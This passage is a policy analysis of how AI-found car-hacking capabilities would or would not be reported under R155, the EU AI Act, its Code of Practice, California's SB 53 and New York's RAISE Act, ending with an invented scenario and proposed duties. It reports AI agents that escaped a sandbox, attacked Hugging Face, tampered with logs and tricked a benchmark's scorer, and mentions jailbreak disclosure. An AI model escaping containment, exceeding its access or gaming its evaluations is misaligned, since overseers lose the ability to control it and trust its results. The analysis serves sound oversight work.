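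UN working groups discussed amendments to R155 in spring 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which summarises their documents, the proposals covered vehicles built in several stages, separate approval of components, and risks from companies that operate automated vehicles. None of the proposals covers attackers who use AI. Germany also asked what the legal basis is for duties that continue after production ends, and what happens to vehicle safety if the maker has gone out of business. If regulators cannot enforce these duties on older cars, the cars most likely to have outdated protection would also be monitored the least.

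### How a carmaker would hear of a capability finding

The Italian criteria list threat-sharing platforms as a possible source of risk information. The car industry has its own platform, the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC), whose members share information on threats and vulnerabilities. National cyber agencies also issue warnings. Maimon recommends further channels, including suppliers' security teams, maintainers of open-source software, and participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which had no carmakers among its launch partners.

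These channels work best for a flaw in a named product, because the recipient can look up which cars contain that product. A finding about an AI model's capabilities may not relate to any particular car. If a carmaker learns that an AI model can now analyse a common type of firmware, the carmaker has to work out for itself which of its risk assessments this affects.

Evaluators could make this easier by reporting their results in the terms the standard uses: how long the attack took, how skilled the person was, what information and equipment they had, and what access they needed. Tests that compare specialists and beginners, with and without the model, would supply the figures for time and skill. The time horizons that AI evaluators usually publish are harder to use because they measure how long a task takes a human without AI, while the rating depends on how long an attacker with AI would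 take.

The carmaker would then have to redo its ratings, and AI can do only part of that work. *GARAGE* (2026) describes 320 experiments in which eight language models analysed four real attacks on vehicles. The models were useful for drafting lists of possible threats but did much worse on the stages in which the attacker runs code on the target (15 per cent coverage) and then controls it (32.5 per cent). The study concludes that experts must still check by hand whether an attack is feasible, because this requires detailed knowledge of the particular system.

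A maker that uses the points method could shorten the work by lowering the time and expertise scores for every remote attack on file and sending its experts only those that move to a higher feasibility rating. This would be easy if the maker has kept the individual scores, but impossible if it has kept only the final ratings.

### How slowly repairs reach cars

A carmaker that notices a new threat promptly may still need months to repair its cars. In May 2024, PCA Cyber Security, the firm that later demonstrated an attack on a Volkswagen ID.4, reported four flaws, which it called PerfektBlue, in Bluetooth software that several carmakers use. The flaws could let an attacker take over the infotainment system. The software's supplier, OpenSynergy, says in its statement *PerfektBlue* that it sent patches to its customers in September 2024.

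The fix then had to pass through the maker of the infotainment unit and the carmaker before it reached dealers, according to Business Motoring's *Software-defined vehicles risk cyberattack, safety systems cannot be fixed remotely*. Some vehicles may still have been unpatched almost a year later. Mercedes says that the researchers contacted it in November 2024, after the supplier had finished its patches. According to Information Security Buzz, the security team at another carmaker, which the researchers did not name, had not received the patch through its normal channels. The researchers also found that several patched units were still vulnerable, probably because makers had not applied the fix to every version of their software.

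Owners can add a further delay. heise online's *PerfektBlue* reports that owners usually have to accept an update before the car installs it, and that those without a contract for wireless updates have to visit a workshop or use a USB stick.

The carmakers' progress is disputed. TechRadar's *Bluetooth security flaws could affect thousands of Mercedes, Volkswagen, Skoda cars* reports the researchers' claim that carmakers had not yet applied the fix, while Mercedes told heise online that it had taken all necessary measures and that an update was available. Both statements could be true of different cars. A supplier can say it has fixed a flaw when it sends out the patch, and a carmaker can say so when it offers the update, but the owner is protected only once the car has installed it. R155's "reasonable timeframe" would mean more if authorities asked what share of affected cars had installed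 the update.

The carmakers may also have had reason not to hurry. Volkswagen said an attacker would have to be within about five to seven metres of the car and the driver would have to approve the connection. heise online agreed that a successful attack was unlikely, but questioned Volkswagen's claim that an intruder could not get beyond the infotainment system. PerfektBlue is therefore good evidence of how many companies a patch has to pass through, but weaker evidence of how fast carmakers would react to an urgent threat.

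Security flaws in the parts that control the car's movement can be harder to fix, so the most dangerous flaws may stay open longest. Most carmakers designed their wireless update systems for the infotainment and telematics units. The eSync Alliance, an industry group that promotes wireless updates, says that many controllers for brakes, steering and driver assistance receive new software only when the car is serviced, or never. The group has an interest in making this sound serious, but its claim is plausible because carmakers buy those controllers from separate suppliers, each with its own way of delivering software.

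The number of flaws to repair may also rise. Maimon cites an analysis of 39 software vulnerabilities published over ten days in spring 2026, of which 18 were in automotive and embedded software. Ten days is too short to show a trend. But if AI does help researchers find flaws faster, carmakers will have more patches to send through the same slow chain of suppliers and workshops, and will have to decide which can wait.

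A carmaker can often act faster on its servers, as Subaru did, than in the car. If it cannot repair an ECU quickly, it might be able to switch off the remote function that gives access to it. This would inconvenience owners and would not stop an attack over Bluetooth, but it could protect a whole fleet until the permanent repair reaches workshops.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets much tighter deadlines for other connected products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product, and submit a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security.

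Cars are largely exempt because Article 2 excludes products covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation. That regulation, which also makes R155 compulsory in the EU, applies to cars, vans, lorries, buses and trailers, and to systems and components designed for them. The exclusion avoids regulating the same product twice, but it leaves a large difference in how quickly attacks must be reported. The maker of a connected doorbell has 24 hours to report an attack, while R155 gives a carmaker no fixed deadline shorter than its annual report.

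The boundary is less clear for products that are only partly automotive. The Bluetooth software that PerfektBlue exploits is also sold for other kinds of device, and the Act probably applies to those versions. Carmakers might then hear of an attack sooner, because their supplier would have to report it. Alarms and trackers that owners or dealers add to a car may also fall under the Act if the vehicle regulation does not cover them. NIS2, a separate EU directive on network security, requires larger carmakers to report significant incidents on their own systems, which could include an intrusion into the servers that unlock cars.

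Extending the Act to cars would speed up reports of attacks but would do little for reports of new capabilities. Volkswagen said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited PerfektBlue, so even a manufacturer covered by the Act would not have had to send the 24-hour warning. Nor would it have to send one if a laboratory showed that an AI model could break into a telematics unit on a test bench, because no criminal would yet have used the method.

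## What AI laws in the EU and the United States require after release

The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover laboratory demonstrations, and most of the AI laws discussed here would not require a developer to report one to anyone. Suppose an outside researcher puts a released model into new agent software, and on a test bench the model gets from an imitation of a carmaker's website to a command that unlocks the doors. The developer confirms the result, but nobody has stolen a car or been hurt. The main exception that would call for a report in this case is a voluntary EU code, which sets no firm deadline for it.

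### High-risk systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include tools for choosing job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73).

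The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
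- serious harm to property or the environment

The test-bench result led to none of these. The word "indirectly" allows for a longer chain of causes, as when a thief has a model write the attack program and runs it a month later, but the chain must still end in harm.

A provider has 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This rule would help with hacking incidents too, since evaluators need the exact version involved.

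However, these duties would seldom apply to a model that can hack cars, because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, and coding assistants are not sold for breaking into cars. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for some systems, to December 2027, and by 12 months for others, to August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as reasons. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is now due in September 2027.

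Article 2(2) excludes AI built into type-approved cars from most of the AI Act, including Articles 72 and 73, even if the system counts as high-risk. Such systems are mainly left to vehicle law. A new Article 60a lets EU countries allow real-world tests of these systems before sale, and companies must report any serious incident during those tests. Under the Act, a company would therefore have to report a serious crash during a trial but not the same crash after the car went on sale. The exclusion does not exempt a general-purpose model that someone uses to attack cars.

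### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 is the part of the Act most relevant to car hacking. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model that used fewer as having systemic risk. Publishing a model's parameters does not exempt its developer from Article 55.

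Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's *Article 55* has required the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

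In the example, the developer would have to consider whether the new ability creates a systemic risk and, if so, reduce that risk. But Article 55 would not require the developer to tell the AI Office about the ability, because the reporting duty covers only serious incidents. The AI Office could ask for the model's technical documentation, which must be up to date and include test results, but it would first need a reason to ask.

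Some dangerous abilities may also fall outside the definition of systemic risk. Even a weak model could try default passwords, as Shah and Curry did on carmakers' login servers. A developer could therefore argue that the ability is not specific to the most advanced models. That argument might be legally sound even though the attack could expose every car connected to those servers.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models want the Commission to focus more narrowly on the most advanced ones. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warn that hundreds of models may exceed the computing threshold within a few years. A narrower focus would make supervision easier, but it could divert attention from older models that new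 agent software has made more dangerous.

### The Code of Practice and capability findings

Developers that sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. Those that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* dates the final version of the code to 10 July 2025.

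The Code requires signatories to assess every model with systemic risk for the risk of "cyber offence", which it defines as enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automating the search for flaws or making attacks much easier for malicious people. A model that could unlock a whole fleet through the carmaker's servers would fit this description well, but one that helped a thief break into a single parked car probably would not.

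Signatories must also monitor their models after release and gather information on what the models can do, as well as on harm. The Code suggests methods such as anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who report flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and log analysis that protects users' privacy. Signatories must consider these examples but do not have to use any particular one. They must also run lighter tests at points they set and justify themselves, which could depend on elapsed time, wider access or larger computing budgets.

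The most useful provision for capability findings requires a signatory to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable released model and to the version of that model with the fewest safeguards. Models that are no riskier than one already assessed as safe are exempt. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules and some basic conditions. It also can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) unless the circumstances are exceptional, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Findings about cars may often need that exception because repairs reach cars slowly.

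A finding would reach the AI Office through the Model Report, in which the developer explains why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The listed examples cover all four ways in which a capability can appear after release:

| How the capability appears | Matching ground for an update |
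|---|---|
| The model had it all along | Evidence that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate, or much better test methods |
| Someone adds tools or computing power | A material change in tools, computing budget or use |
| The developer updates the model | A material change in capabilities |
| The world changes | A condition named in the report has come about, or the assessment no longer holds |

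The test-bench result in the example could count under the second row, and the developer would then have to repeat its full risk assessment. If the developer found the risk unacceptable, it would have to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, as necessary.

However, the developer has a good deal of discretion, because it sets its own capability levels and decides whether a finding undermines its earlier explanation. If its levels for hacking refer only to well-defended systems, as OpenAI's 2025 levels largely did, it might conclude that an attack on a badly defended carmaker does not undermine that explanation.

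The deadlines are also loose. The developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, and must share it with the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The developer confirms an update by approving it under its own procedures. The Code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. If the evaluation took 20 days, approval took five more and the developer used all five days for sharing, the AI Office would receive the updated report after 30 business days. By then the outside evaluator would normally be free to publish, so the public could read about the ability on the same day as the regulator.

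If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities have not changed. A developer might claim that a newly discovered latent capability is not a change because the model is the same as before. The general duty to update would still apply, since the discovery shows that the earlier assessment was wrong.

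### Near misses and incident deadlines

The Code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss is a ground for updating the Model Report, but it has no separate reporting deadline. An agent that got into a carmaker's live servers and was stopped just before it unlocked any cars would probably count as a near miss, while a test on an isolated bench probably would not, because no real car was at risk.

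Once harm occurs, a signatory must meet short deadlines for sending a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The Code does not mention cars, so the last column gives possible examples.

| Type of harm | Deadline | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | An attack permanently disables a region's ambulances |
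| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | A criminal uses a model to take over a carmaker's servers |
| Death | 10 days | A driver dies after an attack on the brakes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Thieves steal hundreds of cars |

The five-day category is important for connected cars because an intrusion into a carmaker's servers may come before any theft or crash. But the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own wording. A developer could therefore argue that a breach counts only if it also causes one of the harms listed in the Act. It seems more natural to count a breach on its own, because the separate deadline would otherwise add little. Latham & Watkins list the criteria for reporting serious incidents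 among the questions the Code leaves open.

Each deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. If nobody links a theft to the model, no deadline starts. To reduce this problem, signatories must also check police reports, news coverage and research papers, and tell users and other companies how to report incidents.

After the first report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause and include any related patterns the developer found in its monitoring, such as data on near misses. It might therefore include earlier capability findings, but it would be written only after an attack had happened.

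### Alerts, evaluations and fines

Regulators can also act before harm occurs. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert does not require that anyone has been harmed, so the panel could send one about the test-bench result if it considered the risk wide enough. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a smaller model as having systemic risk.

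Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could then demand documents and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission could require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

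These powers are strong and well suited to capability findings, but they depend on the right people hearing about a finding. The panel may send an alert but does not have to, and Article 90 does not require the researcher or the developer to inform the panel. In a July 2025 statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter wrote that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan developments at the frontier. They asked for a team to do this and for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. The office may have improved since then.

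The carmaker is not on the list of recipients either. The AI Office must keep the information it receives confidential, and the reporting duties do not require anyone to pass a finding to the authorities that approve vehicles. Developers must keep companies that build products on their models informed about what the models can do. A carmaker might therefore learn something if it used the model in its own voice assistant, but not if it was only a potential victim.

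### The exclusion for testing before release

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Küsters, a digital-policy expert at the think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. On his reading, Article 55 applies to models already on the market. He calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding capability tests before release.

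His argument is convincing for the internal model that drove the attack, but less so for the whole incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, was also involved, and Article 2(8) does not clearly cover tests of a model already on the market. There is also an exception for "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent's escape from a test environment does not fit that definition.

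Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack would have to count as a serious incident to require a report. Under the Act's own definition, OpenAI could argue that the theft of private code and some internal data did not seriously harm anyone's property. The attack looks much more reportable under the Code's five-day category. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July 2026, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. The deadline would have made little difference because OpenAI told the public on 21 July, but it would matter with a developer that preferred to say nothing.

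Article 2(8) also affects when regulators learn of a new ability. If a developer finds before release that its model can attack telematics units, the exclusion applies while the model stays in the laboratory. Once the model goes on sale, a signatory must describe the relevant test results in its Model Report, so the AI Office would normally learn of the ability at release. It might not learn of the ability if the company never sold the model.

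### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who raise concerns about those risks. CalMatters (2025) reports that fines can reach $1 million per violation.

The text of California's law gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law also covers theft of or tampering with a model's parameters if someone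 is hurt as a result.

A capability finding meets none of these conditions, and even a large wave of car thefts might not. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. At $40,000 per car, thieves would have to take 25,000 cars to reach $1 billion.

A single fatal crash might not count as a reportable incident in California either. Suppose a criminal with an ordinary paid account used a model to disable someone's brakes. One death would be far below the catastrophic threshold, and nobody would have tampered with the model's parameters. The developer could also argue that it had not lost control of the model, because the model did what its user asked. If that reading is right, a developer that has signed the EU Code would have 10 days to report a death in Europe, but California would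 not require it to report the same kind of death there.

SB 53 has one category of incident that does not require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out does not count. The category concerns what a model does to its developer, so it would not cover the test-bench result, but it could apply to the attack on Hugging Face.

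### The Hugging Face attack as a test of California's law

According to KQED, the attack did not have to be reported because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thinks it is strong, but that the work is not finished because AI keeps changing.

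The first reason leaves out the deception category. The second overstates the exclusion, which covers only tests designed to bring out deception. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not apply if the agents' efforts to tamper with logs and trick the benchmark's scorer were attempts to deceive OpenAI.

KQED may be right that no report was due. Tricking a scorer is not clearly the same as getting around the developer's monitoring. OpenAI could also argue that a theft of code and internal data, with no one hurt, did not show a materially greater risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A regulator could answer that about 1,200 agents sharing attack methods did show such a risk. The law allows both readings, and an unsure developer has an incentive to choose the one that requires no report.

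If the law applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, two weeks after it told the public. The report would also have been confidential. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* adds that the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. KQED points out that California does require hacked companies to reveal data breaches. A carmaker whose customer records were stolen might have to say so publicly, while the developer of the model that stole them might not.

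KQED noted in July that other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them. Google and Meta have since disclosed some.

### Other routes under California's law

A capability finding could still reach the state indirectly. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could cover the experimental agents that caused the 2026 intrusions, but would not cover a customer's use of a released model.

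Developers must also publish a report before they release a new or substantially modified model, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. New agent software written by an outsider would not trigger this duty, because the developer has not released anything. Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. A company that learned its model had a catastrophic hacking ability could therefore often stay silent, but it would take a legal risk by continuing to say publicly that the model lacked it.

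Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The researcher in the example could contact the Office of Emergency Services, but her finding would not meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and the law does not require the office to investigate it as one. An employee of the developer would have some protection if they warned the authorities about a catastrophic danger. Whistleblowing helps guard against concealment, but it depends on someone being willing to take a risk.

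### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a much shorter reporting deadline than California's law. A developer must report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered more events that caused no harm. It counted a model acting without a user's request, or unauthorised use of a model, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face would have had a good chance of meeting that test. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, so discovering a capability probably does not count on its own. Even the earlier version required some event beyond a successful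 laboratory test.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An audit could reveal that a developer had ignored a capability finding even if there had been no incident to report. But a yearly audit, like a carmaker's annual report under R155, is far too slow to serve as a warning.

The federal arrangement is weaker still. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor or board might well learn that a model can hack cars, but the accord gives regulators no legal right to be told.

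### The case for waiting for harm

There are reasonable arguments for requiring reports only after harm. Regulators can usually establish that someone died or that a carmaker's servers went down, but experts may disagree for months about what a model can do, as they did over Aisle's tests with small models. If developers had to report every suspected ability, the AI Office might receive thousands of reports about attacks that worked only with heavy hints or only on a practice target. A store of confirmed reports would also attract thieves.

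These arguments support requiring confirmation and secrecy, but they are weaker reasons to wait until someone is harmed. Drug regulators already use reports that do not prove the drug caused the harm. A legal text can also refer to capabilities without covering every rumour. The Code of Practice does this by tying its duty to update to a material change in the risk assessment.

The table compares the main duties. The last column shows how each one applies to the example, in which a released model can compromise cars but nobody has been harmed.

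| Law or code | Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does a capability finding without harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Report serious incidents | Listed harm | 2, 10 or 15 days, once the delayed duties apply | National authority or AI Office | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 (systemic risk) | Report serious incidents | Listed harm | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No, but the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks |
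| AI Act, Article 90 | None; the scientific panel may send an alert | Suspected concrete risk at EU level | None | AI Office | Yes, if the panel hears of it and chooses to act |
| Code of Practice, incidents | Report serious incidents | Listed harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | No |
| Code of Practice, Model Report | Update the report | The case for accepting the risk is materially undermined | Reasonable time, then 5 business days after approval | AI Office | Yes, if the developer judges it material |
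| California, SB 53 incidents | Report critical safety incidents | Death, injury or catastrophic harm of listed kinds, or certain deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in urgent cases | No |
| California, SB 53 summaries | Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk | Internal use of models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Only if it affects the risk from internal use |
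| New York, RAISE Act | Report safety incidents | Listed incidents | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably not |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an audit | The calendar | Yearly, from 2028 | — | It does not trigger an audit |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits | — | None enforceable | — | No enforceable duty to report it |

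## What regulators could require: a worked scenario

Under current law, whether a capability finding reaches anyone who can act on it depends partly on luck. The scenario below is invented, including all its people and numbers. It follows one finding day by day to show where it would stop being passed on and which new duties might help.

### From January to day 79

A developer releases a model in January. Before release, its testers had the model try 50 times to take over imitation carmaker servers, and it failed every time. In April, a group of hobbyists publishes free agent software for testing websites, which raises the hacking scores of several models. Nobody repeats the pre-release test, because the model itself has not changed.

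On day 1, in June, an independent researcher runs the model in the new agent software. She has it attack a replica of one carmaker's telematics servers, which she built on isolated computers from a test version that the supplier gives its customers. In 2 of 60 attempts, the agent takes full control of the replica. The same control over the real servers would let it send unlock and engine-stop commands to any connected car of that make. She doesn't test the real servers, because that would mean attacking someone else's system, so she can't be sure they have the same flaw.

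On day 2 she writes to the carmaker's inbox for security flaws. Its engineers find the flaw in the live servers on day 4 and repair it on day 6. Two million cars are now safe from this attack, and the carmaker closes the case.

She also writes to the developer on day 2, but its reward programme covers only ways around the model's safeguards. The model helped her after she truthfully said she was testing a replica, so she did not bypass any safeguards and her email goes to a general inbox. On day 16 an engineer repeats the attack 20 times without success and closes the report. If the true success rate is 1 in 30, the chance of no successes in 20 attempts is $(29/30)^{20}$, or 51 per cent. The researcher sends her full logs on day 30, and by day 37 the developer has run 100 attempts and seen 4 successes.

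The developer now accepts the finding but has no clear duty to tell any carmaker. If it has signed the EU Code of Practice, it could take another six weeks to send the AI Office an updated Model Report. On day 52, thieves who have downloaded the same agent software use the model to break into a second carmaker's servers and steal cars. Those servers have a different flaw, so a warning about the first carmaker's flaw would not have helped.

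| Who | When they know | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Day 1 | Demonstrate the attack on a replica | Test the real servers |
| First carmaker | Day 2 | Confirm and repair its own flaw | Restrict the model |
| Developer | Told on day 2, convinced on day 37 | Restrict the model and search its logs | Repair a carmaker's servers |
| Second carmaker | Day 52, from the thefts | Repair its own servers | Restrict the model |
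| AI Office | About day 79 | Require the developer to reduce the risk | Repair a carmaker's servers |
| Vehicle approval authority | The first carmaker's next annual report | Demand a remedy from the carmaker | Restrict the model |

The researcher had found a flaw in one carmaker's servers and an ability in the model. The carmaker was clearly responsible for the flaw and repaired it within a week. The model's ability put every carmaker with weak servers at risk, but no one was responsible for warning them.

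Her trouble with the developer is realistic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) evidence of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models, so he has a stake in better reporting channels. The two also suggest that developers may stay silent because a written record of a risk could later help people sue them for negligence.

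### Seven possible duties

The first gap opened in January, when the developer filed its test results and never returned to them. A capability file would record which dangerous abilities the developer had tested for, under what conditions and with what success rates, and the developer would have to keep it current after release. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar scheme, in which developers would enter their most advanced models in a confidential national register before release, then confirm or correct each entry twice a year. Developers that failed to comply would be fined a percentage of their turnover. To save work, developers could update entries for only their most capable models, but this looks unwise for hacking abilities, since thieves may well use an older, cheaper model.

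In April, nothing required the developer to repeat its test. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that AI rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a developer must disclose a change or evaluate the model again. A developer could reasonably say that a hobbyist's software is not a change to its model. A law could prevent this dispute by listing better agent software as one of the reasons a developer must re-test.

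*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether periodic reports let regulators monitor agents effectively, and favors ongoing visibility into how agents behave in practice. Such visibility would help with misuse, but in April nobody had yet used the model in this way, so there was no misuse to observe.

Between day 2 and day 37, the developer did too little with the report it had. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) offers a detailed plan for this stage. Anyone who finds a dangerous ability would send the evidence to a coordinator in the US government. Before the public heard about noteworthy reports, the coordinator would pass them to "defenders", the agencies and other bodies able to respond. Developers would also have to set up a procedure for receiving reports from independent researchers.

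The United States briefly imposed a related duty through President Biden's 2023 executive order, which ended in January 2025. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the order required developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to disclose the results of their adversarial tests, including on cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to strengthen this reporting system, so their plan would now need a new legal basis. Voluntary promises are a poor substitute for a legal duty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marks one company down for saying only that it would "aim to" inform governments about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk.

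A reporting duty also needs a standard for checking reports, or a developer could look briefly, find nothing and stay silent. Regulators could require the developer to run enough attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the reported success at least once, which means 89 attempts if the success rate is 1 in 30. They could also require a standard form for disclosures. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), notes that the disclosures about the summer's AI intrusions differed in their level of detail.

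The second carmaker heard nothing until day 52. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a disclosure centre that would receive reports about AI flaws and route them to everyone involved in fixing them. For a finding about cars, the recipients would include carmakers, their suppliers and the vehicle approval authorities. The centre's notice could leave out the attack method but name the type of server and estimate the time, skill and equipment an attacker would need, which carmakers must know for their risk ratings. The second carmaker could then have hired testers to try the same model on its own servers.

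*An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, proposes that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security run such a centre. In June 2026 that bureau used its export powers to cut off access to two Anthropic models. Developers may hesitate to volunteer findings to an office that can shut down their product, so it seems better to keep the centre separate from the agency that enforces the rules.

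After day 37, the replica would still leave some questions open, such as whether a real car would obey an engine-stop command at speed. An independent laboratory with a vehicle test bench could find out. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right, so developers could pay a levy and the regulator could choose the laboratory.

The researcher also took risks that a law could reduce. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to reward programmes that forbid participants to discuss their findings even after the flaw is fixed. They want confidentiality agreements that let researchers tell governments and other affected developers immediately, and publish a general account after a fix or a set period. Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 comes close to this, though it pays nothing. Legal protection could cover good-faith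 tests on replicas or on the researcher's own car, but not break-ins at a carmaker's live servers.

On day 37, nobody knew whether criminals had already found the same method. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments collect aggregated data on use, such as how much models are used in each sector and region and how far applications let them use tools. They cite the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies and can compel businesses to answer surveys. They add that voluntary requests may skew the data towards companies on good terms with the government. In the scenario, a regulator could ask every developer how many sessions had involved agents contacting carmakers' servers, and receive only the totals.

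The payers and deadlines in this table are suggestions based on the scenario.

| Duty | Trigger | Who pays | Deadline | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a capability file | Release, then every new result | Developer | Before release, then 5 business days after a result | The EU Code's Model Report |
| Re-test | Update, better agent software, price cut or three months | Developer | 30 days | FDA's power to require trials after approval |
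| Report capability findings | One verified success at something the file does not list | Developer | 72 hours for a first notice, 15 days for a full report | The 15-day rule for unexpected side effects |
| Independent bench test | A dispute, or a possible effect on a car's movement | Levy on large developers | 30 days | Approval authorities' tests of vehicles under R155 |
| Confidential notice to industry | The coordinator finds a report credible | Government | 24 hours | CERT/CC's coordination of software flaws |
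| Protect outside researchers | Good-faith testing under published rules | Developer, including rewards | Reply in 2 working days, result of checks in 15 days, publication normally after 90 | The EU Code's ban on retaliation, and Pwn2Own's 90 days |
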